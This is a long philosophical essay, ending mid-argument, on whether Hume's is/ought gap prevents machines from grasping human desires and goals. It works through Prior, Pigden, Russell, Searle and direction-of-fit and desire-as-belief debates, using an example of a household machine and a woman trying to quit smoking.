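# Does the is/ought gap keep machines from grasping human desires and goals?

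## The argument, and three things "grasping a goal" can mean

The is/ought problem in moral philosophy concerns how to get from facts about how things are to conclusions about how they ought to be. Tax records might show that most people in a town cheat on their taxes, but no quantity of records seems to establish that they ought not to. Philosophers have argued over this step since the eighteenth century, and writers on artificial intelligence have since taken it up because computers appear to work entirely on data about how things are. From this, one might conclude that a machine can never grasp what people want or are aiming at, since wants and aims seem to lie on the "ought" side of the gap. We can call this reasoning "the gap argument".

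### What Hume complained of

The is/ought problem goes back to a paragraph in the Scottish philosopher David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*, in a section published in 1740 called *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*. Hume noticed that the moral writers he had read would begin by proving the existence of God or making observations about human affairs, in sentences built on "is" and "is not". Then, without notice, every sentence had an "ought" or an "ought not" in it. Hume thought the change was almost imperceptible but very important. He argued that "ought" expresses a new relation, so a writer who introduces it must explain it and also give a reason for how it can be deduced from entirely different relations, which he said "seems altogether inconceivable".

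Hume may only be complaining that an explanation is missing, or he may be claiming that nobody could ever supply one. Philosophers call the stronger claim Hume's law: no normative conclusion follows from purely descriptive premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* reports heated debate about what he meant by each of his main theses on morals and how he argued for them.

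The paragraph closes a longer attack on philosophers who believed that reason alone can tell right from wrong, much as it finds truths in geometry. Hume argued that morals move people to act and reason by itself never does, so morals cannot be conclusions of reason. He also argued that an observer who examines a wilful murder in every light will find "certain passions, motives, volitions and thoughts" but no further fact that is the vice. The observer finds the vice only by looking inward and noticing a feeling of disapproval.

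In Hume's murder example, the observer finds the murderer's motives but not the wrongness of the act. This matters for machines because it means Hume counted what the man wanted as a matter of fact.

### Descriptive, normative, purposive

A descriptive statement is about how things are, were or will be, while a normative one is about what ought to be, what is good, or what there is reason to do. The legal researcher Francisco de Abreu Duarte illustrates the difference in *AI, Hume and a guillotine*. It is a descriptive statement that John walks his dog without a leash in the Boboli gardens and the dog bites a child. It is a normative statement that nobody should walk a dog there without a leash. The rule seems to follow from the bite, but de Abreu Duarte points out that we train police dogs to bite criminals and approve when they do. The rule also depends on the unspoken value we place on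 people's physical safety, especially children's. When such a value is stated, it becomes a bridge premise, which links facts to an "ought".

A sentence's topic does not determine whether it is descriptive or normative. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) gives two examples about ethics: "Many people find deception to be unethical" is descriptive, while "Lying is unethical" is normative. Sentences about wants can also be descriptive. "The murderer wanted the inheritance" describes a man, and a detective can be right or wrong about it.

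The wanting itself, by contrast, is purposive, meaning that it aims at bringing about some outcome, whether or not the outcome is good. In a footnote, Hume imagines a thief who climbs in at a window by a ladder and takes every care to cause no disturbance. (Hume was arguing against a theory that an action is wrong because of the false beliefs it produces. This thief deceives nobody, so on that theory he would be innocent.) The thief uses the ladder and keeps quiet in order to steal, so his goal is plainly purposive, even though it is bad.

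Such a thief may think "I ought to have brought a longer ladder". Philosophers disagree over whether this "ought" gives him any real reason to act, but nobody mistakes it for a moral claim. Hume describes a man who reaches for a fruit that he wrongly believes to be delicious, and who chooses a way of reaching it that will not work. Hume saw no moral fault in either the man's mistake about his end or his mistake about the means.

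### The argument in four lines

With those words in place, the gap argument comes to this:

1. A machine holds only descriptive representations.
2. Nothing normative or purposive can be got from descriptive representations.
3. Human desires and goals are normative or purposive.
4. So a machine cannot grasp them.

This is a reconstruction, and few authors state the whole of it. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, holds premises 1 and 2 about the data engineers use to try to teach machines human values. De Abreu Duarte holds premise 1 about machine learning. Kim and colleagues hold premise 2 for ethics, which also appears in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher and early critic of artificial intelligence, came close to the conclusion but argued instead from human needs and concerns.

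Several of these positions are narrower than the four-line argument. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* denies that anyone can work out what we ought to do just by studying what people do or already believe. But it also allows that there may be good reasons to train machines to identify and understand human values, which would be odd if machines could not understand them at all. De Abreu Duarte's position is similarly narrow. He imagines a system that learns to rank doctoral applicants from thousands of past applications, including photographs, and treats high grades, a top university and being white as signs of a good candidate. He writes that such a system has no moral data, "simply raw descriptive statements". Yet by his own account, people also gave it an objective, to select the best candidates.

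The closest match to the whole argument is *The Dark Side of Cognition Hypothesis*, a post by Berg (2021) on the forum LessWrong. Berg divides all cognition into two domains. Descriptive cognition models what is the case, while normative cognition evaluates and decides, and Berg connects it with Hume's "ought". He claims that within any one mind, descriptive cognition cannot model normative cognition, because the evidence about how evaluation works is available only in the act of evaluating. This is roughly premise 2 restated as a claim about the architecture of minds. Berg therefore predicts that researchers who build machines from what they can describe of their own minds will tend to leave evaluation out, and he thinks they have. In a 2017 paper by Lake and colleagues on machines that learn and think like people, he counts 23 sections on the present and future of the field, of which only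 three, "counting generously", touch on evaluation.

One paper is weak evidence for a claim about a whole field, as Berg partly admits, and it predates today's large language models. More importantly, Berg wants researchers to build normative cognition into machines with help from the humanities, because novels and works of philosophy record one mind's values for other minds to study. The barrier he describes lies within a single mind. On his account, machines lack something their builders have neglected but could supply, so even Berg does not accept line 4.

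### Knowing, having and judging

Much of the difficulty comes from the verb "grasp". Suppose Ana has decided to quit smoking. On the fourth evening, she asks the machine that runs her household where her cigarettes are. The machine has a record of the packet, which is in the drawer under the coats.

In one sense, grasping Ana's goal means knowing what she wants. She probably wants a cigarette, and at the same time she wants to be a person who does not smoke. Or she may want the packet so that she can throw it away. Each of these is a claim about Ana that her sister could make just as well as the machine.

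Grasping a goal can mean having it as one's own. Ana's sister may know that Ana means to stop and not care whether she succeeds, whereas a friend who has adopted the goal hides the matches to help her. In this sense, whether a machine grasps a goal depends on what the machine itself aims at. It may aim at giving correct answers or, if the manufacturer trained it on customers' ratings, at whatever earns a good rating from Ana. Or nothing inside it may deserve to be called an aim.

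Grasping a goal can also mean judging whether it is worth pursuing and how much it should count against other things. The machine could simply tell Ana, since she is an adult and they are her cigarettes. It could mention her resolution and then tell her. If she asked it on Sunday to refuse her on Thursday, perhaps it should refuse. Two people who agree on every fact about Ana and the machine may still disagree about what it ought to do.

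The answers can vary separately. If the machine in Ana's hallway came from a tobacco company, her wants would stay the same, and what the machine ought to do would hardly change, unless one thinks that a company's machine owes something to the company. But its aim would presumably be quite different. If Ana instead dropped her resolution, what she wants would change, and very likely what the machine ought to do would too, though its aim might stay exactly the same.

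*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which criticises treating human preferences as the foundation of alignment, makes a similar separation. One thesis it discusses is that human behaviour is well modelled as an approximate attempt to satisfy preferences. Another is that a machine aligned with a single person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible. The paper argues against treating preferences as basic in either role, but the theses are independent. Somebody could have a perfect model of Ana's preferences and still wonder whether to open the drawer. Hume drew a related distinction between judging and being moved: "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it."

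In line 4, a reader who thinks of a pocket calculator, which wants nothing, takes "cannot grasp" to mean "cannot have" and agrees. A reader who thinks of Hume's paragraph takes it to mean "cannot judge" and may agree as well. But the conclusion is then used as if it meant "cannot know", so that the machine has no idea what Ana wants and is therefore useless to her. Any of these claims might be true, but support for one is not support for another.

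Even a statement of Hume's law can confuse inference with motivation. An opinion piece in the Greek newspaper To Vima gives the law as "facts do not entail motivation for action". Hume did argue, in the same section of the *Treatise*, that reason alone moves nobody to act. But that is a claim about what produces action, whereas the is/ought paragraph is about which statements can be deduced from which. The newspaper's wording turns a rule about inference into a rule about who or what can have goals.

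To get from premise 3 to the conclusion, the argument also needs an unstated assumption, that grasping something normative or purposive requires a representation that is itself normative or purposive. How strong this assumption is depends on what "grasping" means. If it means having, the assumption is almost trivial, since to have a goal just is to be in a state that aims at an outcome. If it means knowing, the assumption is strong, since it implies that an accurate description of Ana's craving would leave out something one needs in order to know about the craving. If it means judging, the assumption is that a judge needs at least one normative premise to start from, and the dispute is then about where a machine could get one.

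### Two claims in premise 3

Premise 3, that human desires and goals are normative or purposive, joins two claims with an "or". Human goals are purposive almost by definition. The claim that they are normative is much stronger, and the burglar is a problem for it, because his goal is fully a goal, yet nobody ought to pursue it. A defender can answer that even the burglar sees something good in the silver. Perhaps he does, but that would show how the silver looks to him, and whether his goal is good would remain a separate question.

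Writers on the mind move easily from one claim to the other. Berg lists six things that an agent must settle to get from a point A to a desired point B. Four are descriptive, such as where A is and which routes are possible. He counts the other two, which destination is preferable and which route is preferable, as normative. The burglar settles both before he leaves home. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) uses the maxim that no "ought" comes from an "is" in a computational theory of goals. Its examples of behaviour that prediction and control of the environment alone can't easily explain include play and creative pursuits in humans and other animals. A child stacking blocks has a purpose, but it would be strange to say that the blocks ought to be in a stack.

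If premise 3 has to be split, so does premise 2. One part is roughly Hume's law, that nothing normative can be derived from descriptions. The other is that nothing purposive can be derived from them, and someone can accept Hume's law without accepting this.

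## What logic forbids, and what it leaves open

Hume's law is a claim about entailment. Premises entail a conclusion when it is impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. "John owns a dog" and "every dog John owns bites" entail that John owns a dog that bites. According to Hume's law, no number of sentences like these entails that John ought to use a leash.

In 1960 Arthur Prior, a logician from New Zealand, used only elementary logic to construct counterexamples to the law, which can look too obvious to need a proof. He published them in his paper *The Autonomy of Ethics*.

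### Tea-drinkers and New Zealanders

Prior's best-known example starts from the sentence "Tea-drinking is common in England". If a sentence is true, it stays true when we add "or" and any other sentence. So the sentence about tea entails "Tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot". The premise is descriptive, and the conclusion contains an "ought".

Even if the "or" sentence is classified as descriptive, descriptive premises can still entail a normative conclusion. Someone might classify it that way because the part about tea is enough to make it true, so it gives nobody a reason to shoot anyone. But together with another descriptive premise, that tea-drinking is not common in England, it entails that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is clearly normative. The added premise is false, but an argument can be valid with false premises.

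The philosopher Charles Pigden (2025), in a review of the book *Barriers to Entailment*, presents this as a dilemma in which Hume's law fails either way. If the "or" sentence is normative, we have derived it from a fact about tea. If it is descriptive, we have used it to derive a duty to shoot people. Daniel Singer (2015), in *Mind the Is-Ought Gap*, points out that the same problem arises for any scheme that sorts every sentence into exactly one of two categories and forbids arguments from one to the other.

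Singer gives two reasons not to restrict the law to plain sentences such as "Lauren ought to leave". First, the law should also cover "Either Jane ought to eat tomato soup, or Ange ought to buy garlic bread", which is complicated but is still a claim about what ought to happen. Second, some plain "ought" sentences do follow from facts. In an example from the philosopher Gideon Rosen, "to flurg" means to do something that one ought not to do in front of children. "Lauren is in front of children" then entails "Lauren ought not to flurg".

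### Repairing the law

In 1989, Pigden proposed a repair that started from an old idea about logic, that a valid argument only draws out what its premises already contain. Prior's example is as much a problem for this idea as for Hume's law, because the same reasoning takes us from "Tea-drinking is common in England" to "Either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs". But that argument stays valid if we replace "hedgehogs" with any other word of the same grammatical type. Pigden proved that the same is true of any word that appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in its premises.

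This answers both halves of the dilemma. When we derive the "or" sentence from the fact about tea, we could replace its "ought" clause with any other clause and the inference would still be valid. When we use the "or" sentence to reach the conclusion about shooting, the inference depends on that "ought", so the argument already had a normative premise. On Pigden's account, then, we can't derive an "ought" from an "is" for the same reason that we can't derive a substantive conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention them.

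Pigden's theorem doesn't apply to logical words, a weakness he acknowledges. "It is raining" entails "it is not the case that it is not raining", where "not" appears only in the conclusion, but we can't replace it at random and keep the entailment valid. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, treats "ought" as a logical word too. In most such systems, "if you ought to sit, you may sit" follows from any premise, and we can't replace its "ought" and "may" at random either. Pigden therefore has to deny that deontic logic is really logic.

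Greg Restall and Gillian Russell (2010), in *Barriers to Implication*, instead compared Hume's law with other barriers that hardly anyone disputes, such as that no universal conclusion follows from particular premises and that no conclusion about the future follows from premises about the past. Prior's trick works against these too. "Moore was an Apostle" (a member of a Cambridge society) entails "Either Moore was an Apostle or all the Cambridge spies were Apostles". Nobody has concluded from this that we can deduce general truths from single cases. It seems more likely that we have stated the barriers carelessly.

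Logicians use models to make their claims precise. A model is a complete imagined situation, which settles what exists and what is true of it. Pigden gives the example of a model that contains only two of the Cambridge spies, Burgess and Maclean, both of whom fled to Russia. In it, "Burgess and Maclean fled to Russia" and "All the Cambridge spies fled to Russia" are both true. If we add Blunt and Cairncross, who did not flee there, the first sentence stays true but the second becomes false. Enlarging a model in this way can make a true universal sentence false, but never a true particular one.

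For "ought", the model contains many possible worlds, some of which are marked as "superb", meaning that everything in them is as it ought to be. Something ought to be the case if it is the case in all the superb worlds. We then change only which worlds count as superb. "Tea-drinking is common in England" stays true however we do this, but "All New Zealanders ought to be shot" becomes false if any superb world contains an unharmed New Zealander.

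Restall and Russell counted a sentence as normative only if, in every model where it is true, changing the superb worlds could make it false. Peter Vranas, in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"* (2010), observed that this definition is too strict because it excludes "Every citizen ought to vote", which is clearly normative. In *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2022), Russell relaxed the definition so that a sentence is normative if changing the superb worlds can make it false in at least one model where it is true. She developed the approach at length in her 2023 book *Barriers to Entailment*.

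Her theorem applies when no change of superb worlds can make the premises false but some change can make the conclusion false. The premises then do not entail the conclusion, unless their truth guarantees it under every choice of superb worlds. The proof is short. If there is no such guarantee, we can find a model where the premises are true and change its superb worlds so that the conclusion is false. The change cannot make the premises false, so we have true premises and a false conclusion, and the argument is invalid.

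The step from "tea-drinking is common in England" to the "or" sentence falls under the "unless" clause, because if the first sentence is true, the "or" sentence is true whatever the superb worlds are like. The premises of the argument for shooting are normative when taken together, because a change of superb worlds can make them false, so the law does not apply to that argument.

The clause also allows a more serious exception. Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can". George Mavrodes noted in 1964 that, if this is right, "Jones cannot reach the drowning man" entails "It is not the case that Jones ought to reach him", which is a normative conclusion from a fact about Jones. Russell accepts the argument as valid, since if no possible world has Jones reaching the man, no superb world does either. Facts can therefore rule out a duty, at least when they make it impossible to carry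 out.

Singer reaches a similar result with a simpler argument. He assumes only that the truth of a normative sentence depends on how the world is and which norms are in force. A descriptive sentence rules out some ways the world might be but never rules out any norms. Suppose Rachel hasn't decided whether she ought to give to charity. She leaves open both that the norms require her to give and that they permit her not to. Any descriptive premise she already accepts leaves both possibilities open. A valid argument can't rule out anything its premises leave open, so accepting the conclusion leaves her as undecided as before.

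Singer takes Hume to mean that although some arguments from "is" to "ought" are valid, we learn nothing new from them about what ought to be done in the situation the premises describe. On this reading, the conclusions that Hume's law forbids depend on the premises, so Singer doesn't have to sort every sentence as either an "is" or an "ought", which caused the problem in the tea example.

These proofs are good evidence that Hume's law, carefully stated, is true, but much weaker evidence for the larger ideas people attach to it. Pigden notes that we can't deduce claims about the future from the past, yet nobody concludes from this that claims about the future can't be true. By the same reasoning, Hume's law doesn't support the view that value claims are neither true nor false.

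### Searle's promise

Prior's examples get their "ought" by a trick with "or". The American philosopher John Searle, in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964), tried to get one from an ordinary event. Slightly shortened, his derivation goes like this:

1. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. So Jones has put himself under an obligation to pay.
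4. So Jones is under an obligation to pay.
5. So Jones ought to pay.

Searle knew that the lines don't follow from one another by logic alone, so he supplied extra premises. The step from 1 to 2 requires a fact about English, that saying these words in the right conditions is promising, and it requires that those conditions hold. (They would not if Jones and Smith were acting in a play.) The step from 2 to 3 requires the premise that to promise is to undertake an obligation. The later steps depend on other things being equal. For instance, Jones may not have to pay if Smith is going to spend the money on atrocities. Searle held that these additions were all facts, tautologies or descriptions of how people use words, and that none was a moral principle.

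The usual objection is that one of them is a moral principle, that people ought to keep their promises. Searle replies that anyone who denies this principle hasn't understood the word "promise". But that defence makes line 2 harder to establish. Sikora (1975) accepts that having promised entails having at least some obligation, but denies that we can establish on purely factual grounds that someone has promised. The word "flurg" has the same feature. To know that Lauren flurged, we need to know both what she did and whether she ought to have done it in front of children. If the meaning of "promise" includes an obligation, then we already accept the obligation when we call Jones's words a promise, and the bridge premise is hidden between lines 1 and 2.

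Another objection is that the derivation can be read as an outsider's report. Searle imagines an anthropologist who studies the Anglo-Saxons and works through all five lines without endorsing their customs. For her, line 2 means that Jones did what these people call promising, and line 5 means that according to them he ought to pay. Every line is then descriptive, so the derivation never gets from "is" to "ought". Searle answers that we can read the lines this way but don't have to, and that the derivation is valid when we take them at face value.

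Sikora's objection seems to me harder to answer, since it applies to the face-value reading that Searle insists on. But the anthropologist matters more for the gap argument. She can work out from descriptions exactly what Jones has committed himself to, what Smith expects and what the neighbours will say if Jones doesn't pay, all without violating Hume's law.

### What the law means for machines

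If Hume's law is true in Russell's form or Singer's, it is true for everybody, because the theorems are about sentences and models, whoever is reasoning. Singer's Rachel is a human being, and she can no more deduce a duty from bare facts than a computer can. Since people come to believe they ought to do things, they must either start with some normative premises or acquire them by something other than deduction. The gap argument has to show that machines can do neither, and Hume's law doesn't help show that.

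The law also doesn't limit what a mind or a machine can represent, because we can represent a claim without being able to deduce it. Weather records up to today don't entail that it will rain tomorrow, yet a forecasting program can represent tomorrow's rain. Russell discusses another case, adapted from the philosopher David Lewis. Two gods live on different mountains, and one is generous while the other is angry. Each knows every truth that can be put without words like "I" and "here". Neither can deduce "I am the angry god", because everything they know is equally true for both of them. But either god can understand that sentence and wonder whether it is true.

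Pigden's hedgehog example also applies to machine learning. A digital photograph is a list of numbers for the brightness and colour of each dot. The list doesn't contain the word "hedgehog", so by his theorem it cannot entail that the picture shows a hedgehog. Software still learns to recognise hedgehogs in photographs. If Pigden is right that this barrier and the is/ought gap have the same source, it would be odd to treat the hedgehog barrier as a minor point of logic and the is/ought gap as a limit on what machines can grasp.

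The sentence "Ana wants a cigarette" isn't normative by Russell's test, because Ana still wants her cigarette however we change which worlds are superb. Gerhard Schurz, who proved another version of Hume's law in the 1990s, also classed "it is desired" as a descriptive expression, in a passage that Russell quotes. Unless calling something a desire is already to evaluate it, Hume's law doesn't bear on whether a machine can know what Ana wants. Pigden's theorem does prevent a machine from deducing that Ana wants something from premises that never mention wanting, but it prevents Ana's sister from doing so too.

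### Does learning need a bridge too?

Ana's sister and the software both rely mainly on inferences that go beyond their evidence, which philosophers call ampliative, rather than on deduction. Russell had defended Hume's law by comparing it to other barriers to deduction, such as the one between particular and universal claims. P. D. Magnus and Jon Mandle use the same comparison in *What kind of is-ought gap is there and what kind ought there be?* to reply that scientists regularly and rightly cross those other barriers by ampliative inference, even though deduction can't cross them. Scientists melt one sample of bismuth and infer the melting point of bismuth in general. They posit electrons, which nobody has seen, to explain what they do see.

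Singer's proof does not extend to ampliative arguments, because it relies on the conclusion being no stronger than the premises, and ampliative conclusions are stronger by definition. He adds that one could invent an ampliative logic with a rule that leads from "snow is white" to "Rachel ought to donate to charity". That rule would be absurd, but it shows that an ampliative logic can easily take us from "is" to "ought" and that the difficulty is in making that step with good reason.

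A defender of the gap argument can reply that if a good inference needs something to make it good, induction may need a bridge premise just as deduction does. Magnus and Mandle report that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued along these lines. Suppose someone says that Jack is in great pain, that you could easily help him, and that you therefore have a duty to help. Some principle has to make this a good argument. It can't be a principle of deduction, or generalisation from past cases, since that would assume that you had such duties in the past. Dworkin concluded that the argument must contain a hidden moral assumption.

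Magnus and Mandle answer with a debate about ordinary science. Chemists generalise from one sample of bismuth but not from one sample of wax, because every piece of bismuth is the same element and waxes vary. John Norton, a philosopher of science, thinks chemists should state this fact as an extra premise. Ingo Brigandt thinks they can leave it unstated, as a rule of inference that anyone who understands the word "bismuth" follows. Magnus and Mandle say the choice is practical, because both methods allow the same conclusions and carry the same risk of error.

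They then apply this to "ought". Suppose Nate is about to step into an open pit without noticing, so I ought to warn him. We could say this inference has a gap, and fill it with the premise that one ought to warn people who are about to fall into pits. Or we could treat the step from the pit to the warning as a rule that sensible people follow, in which case no premise is missing. Nate is better off with a friend who warns him without stopping to look for the premise. But spelling it out may help if the friend meets someone from a country where falling into pits is thought to be lucky, because the two of them can then argue about it.

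I think this answers Dworkin less fully than it appears to. If the same commitment can be stated as a premise or as a rule, moving it into the rule doesn't remove it. Dworkin himself allowed that the hidden element might be an assumption about good moral reasoning rather than a premise. So the defender is right that anyone who learns what ought to be done needs some kind of bridge with normative content.

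But it doesn't follow that a machine can't have one. Suppose engineers train a system on thousands of situations that people have marked "you ought to warn him" or "you needn't bother". The system may learn to go from pits to warnings much as Nate's friend does. It would get its bridge from the people who marked the situations, as a child presumably gets its first bridges from its parents. Someone may still doubt that the system is judging anything, or that the people marked the situations well. Those doubts need separate arguments, because Hume's law applies equally to the child.

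The premise that links what people do to what they want doesn't have to be normative. To infer from Ana's search through the coats that she wants a cigarette, one needs to assume something like "people tend to look for what they want". That is a generalisation about people, and it may be wrong about some of them. The right generalisation could be very hard to find, and the evidence may not settle which one it is, but this is an empirical difficulty of the kind chemists face when they study wax.

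Premise 1 of the gap argument is that machines hold only descriptive representations. But language models learn from text full of "oughts", such as sermons and advice columns. If a machine can accept "one ought to keep one's promises" as a premise, it has a normative premise and can deduce further duties from it without breaking any law of logic. A defender of premise 1 will say that the machine can only treat the sentence as an anthropologist would, as a record of what people say. The defender may be right, but no theorem about entailment can settle the matter. Even that descriptive knowledge would be enough for the machine to know what Ana wants.

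## How a desire differs from a belief

Hume's law concerns only half of premise 2. The other half is the claim that nothing purposive can come from descriptive representations, and whether that is true depends on what a desire is. Suppose Ana believes that the kitchen window is open, and her sister wants it to be open. Both have the same state of affairs in mind. The sister's desire may have content that Ana's belief lacks, such as that an open window would be good, or it may have the same content but play a different role in her mind. If only the role differs, a mind with only descriptive representations could still want things.

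### The shopper and the detective

The usual starting point is an example from section 32 of *Intention* (1957), by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If neither makes a mistake, the two lists match. But suppose both lists have "butter" on them, and the man has margarine in his basket. The detective has written the wrong word and can correct his mistake by crossing it out. The shopper has picked up the wrong item, and changing the word on his list wouldn't correct that.

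The difference, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, now goes by the name "direction of fit". The detective's list should match the world, as a belief should. With the shopper's list, as with a desire, it is the world that should change. (Anscombe herself was writing about intention and the knowledge we have of our own actions. Frost (2012), who builds a theory of intentional action on her distinction between mistakes in judgement and mistakes in performance, describes direction of fit as the usual way of understanding it.)

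A stranger who found the two lists in the street could not tell which was the shopper's and which was the detective's. The shopper's "butter" may mean "buy butter", which would make its content directive, but if so, that is because of how he uses the list. If somebody else did his own shopping from the detective's notebook, its "butter" would come to mean "buy butter" too.

The example relies on two people who know what their lists are for. Nobody inside Ana's head reads some of her thoughts as records and others as instructions, so an account of desire has to explain the difference without assuming such a reader.

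### Smith's account of the two roles

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the Australian philosopher Michael Smith replaced the "should" in direction of fit with facts about how mental states behave. Very roughly, a belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person perceives that it is not so, while a desire that it be so tends to survive and disposes the person to bring it about. If Ana believes that a window is open and her sister wants it open, and they both see that it is shut, Ana stops believing that it is open, but her sister still wants it open and gets up to open it.

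Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, think Smith's test states the idea admirably but argue that it fails. Their character Fred is sure that it won't rain. He sees enormous black clouds coming and agrees that it looks like rain, but he stays sure. Smith's test seems to count Fred's belief as a desire for dry weather. In the opposite case, Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, but only while they are doing well. She really does want them to win, yet her desire disappears when she sees that they are losing, much as a belief would.

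Smith wrote only of what "tends" to happen, so a few exceptions don't refute his account. Circularity is a more serious worry. An experienced driver on a hot, dry road often sees what look like puddles ahead, but she has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry, because she knows the puddles are illusions. A perception threatens a belief only if the person takes the perception to be accurate. Taking it to be accurate is itself a belief, and belief is what Smith set out to explain. Sobel and Copp try several repairs. One requires the person to regard the perception as evidence, but that is also a belief. Another allows any state with the opposite content to play the role of the perception, but then desires can fail to survive too, since a settled contentment with never having seen Paris would tend to end the desire to see it.

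These objections show that we can't define belief by direction of fit and then use the definition to pick out beliefs one at a time. They are less of a problem for the idea that beliefs and desires play different roles. We can't explain what a buyer is without mentioning sellers, but we can explain both by describing a sale. Similarly, someone who thinks that roles define mental states can describe belief, desire, perception and action together, as parts of one system. On this view, the driver's knowledge about mirages is another part of that system.

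Smith's account also belongs to a larger family of theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. The philosopher Dennis Stampe objected with the example of a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault. The belief makes her so nervous that she serves that way, though she doesn't want to double-fault. One reply is that desires have the job of producing what they are about, whereas the tennis player's belief produces the fault by accident. (The next section discusses what could give a physical state a job.) Another objection is that no action can satisfy some desires, such as the desire never to have been born. Defenders reply either that these are wishes rather than desires, or that the disposition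 to act exists but sensible people never act on it.

### Can a belief move anyone by itself?

Smith wanted direction of fit to support the Humean theory of motivation, that people act only when they have a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Law, in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, describes a strict divide between the two, in which no belief can motivate someone to act without a separate desire. Smith argued that having a reason that moves you means having a goal, that having a goal means being in a state that the world must fit, and that any such state is a desire.

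In *Desire as Belief* (1988, reprinted 1999), the American philosopher David Lewis gives his opponents a good example to use against the theory. In it, your department has to hire either Neiss, an old friend and a fair-minded, sensible colleague, or Meane, who is the opposite of all this but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good, all things considered. Your belief seems to have moved you to act against everything you wanted.

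Lewis, himself a Humean, replied that some desires are warm and others cold. You look forward with pleasure to having Neiss down the corridor. You also want to hire the best candidate, though the thought gives you no such pleasure, and nobody claimed that only warm desires can move us. This reply makes the Humean theory easier to defend but less exciting, because a desire no longer has to feel like anything and only has to work like the shopper's list.

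Opponents can then ask why a single state could not work like both lists, so that your belief that hiring Meane would be good is also a desire to hire him. Smith thought such a state incoherent, since the same contrary perception would have to remove it as a belief and leave it in place as a desire. Lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare reply that this confuses two contents. Somebody who believes that racism is wrong wants there to be less racism; she does not want to make racism wrong. Seeing a lot of racism does not count against her belief, and her desire can still move her to reduce it. The notes conclude that Smith's remaining argument is an appeal to simplicity, since we can explain what people do without assuming such double states.

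### Wanting as believing good

Lewis had a stronger argument than simplicity against the view that desires are beliefs about the good. He tried to prove that a precise version of the view is inconsistent with the rules for changing one's mind rationally. The view matters for the gap argument because, if it were true, a desire would be a belief with normative content.

The thesis is that a rational person desires a thing exactly as strongly as she believes it is good. In symbols, V(A) = C(A°), where V(A) is how much she values A's being true and C(A°) is the probability she gives to A° (pronounced "A halo"), the proposition that A is good. For simplicity, a thing is either good or not, and values run from 0 to 1.

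Lewis's 1988 proof used some heavy algebra, but he published a simpler one in 1996, which an invented example can illustrate. A woman has just taken over a garden and doesn't know what the previous owner planted. It may or may not rain tonight, and rain may or may not be good for the garden. Knowing nothing else, she treats the four combinations as equally likely. Then a neighbour who has seen the forecast and knows the flower beds tells her, "Either it will rain tonight, or rain would be good." This excludes the combination in which it stays dry and rain would not be good, and the other three remain equally likely.

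| | Before the remark | After the remark |
|---|---|---|
| It rains, and rain is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| It rains, and rain is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| It stays dry, and rain would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| It stays dry, and rain would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Before the remark, the probability that rain is good is 1/4 + 1/4, or 1/2. If the gardener learned that it was raining, only the top two rows would remain, and the probability would still be 1/2. So whether it rains and whether rain is good are independent.

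After the remark, the probability that rain is good is 1/3 + 1/3, or 2/3. But rain is good in only one of the two rows in which it rains, so the probability that rain is good, given that it rains, is still 1/2. According to the thesis, the gardener now wants rain to degree 2/3. When she then hears rain on the shed roof, her desire has to drop to 1/2.

Lewis held that this drop is irrational. How much you value rain depends on how good things would be with the rain falling, so hearing it fall should not change how much you value it. Philosophers call this requirement invariance. If the thesis and invariance are both true, the goodness of a thing must always be independent of whether it happens, but a single remark from a neighbour can end that independence. Lewis concluded that we have to give up either the thesis or the standard rules for updating probabilities, and he thought it obvious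 that we should give up the thesis.

### Ways around the proof

In *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989), the philosopher Huw Price proposed a small change to the formula. How much the gardener wants rain should equal the probability that rain is good *given that it rains*, or V(A) = C(A°|A). This probability is 1/2 before the remark, after it, and when she hears the rain, so the contradiction disappears.

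Lewis accepted that Price's formula was consistent but thought his opponents wouldn't want what it implied. As Campbell (2017) reconstructs the reply in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, the formula amounts to valuing each thing by the probability that something objectively good happens, given that thing. Any two rational people who started with the same probabilities and saw the same evidence would then have to want the same things. Lewis's opponents were supposed to think that beliefs fix desires but that two such people could still want different things.

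Campbell answers that they can differ if each person has her own standard of what counts as a good outcome. He also argues that the proof begs the question. Lewis represents "it rains" and "rain is good" as two logically independent propositions, as in the table. But Campbell derives from the thesis that the probability of "rain is good" must equal the probability of a good outcome given rain, so someone who holds the thesis should never have accepted the table. Campbell discusses a weak point in this rebuttal. Lewis had argued in earlier work that no proposition's probability can always match a conditional probability in this way, though that result is controversial too.

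Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, find a different gap in Lewis's argument. Lewis assumed that "rain is good" expresses the same proposition whoever thinks it and whatever else they believe. Suppose instead that it means something like "rain scores well by my present estimates". The neighbour's remark changes the gardener's estimates, so it may also change which proposition these words express. In the calculation, the probability of the old proposition rose from 1/2 to 2/3, but that proposition may no longer be the one that matches her desire.

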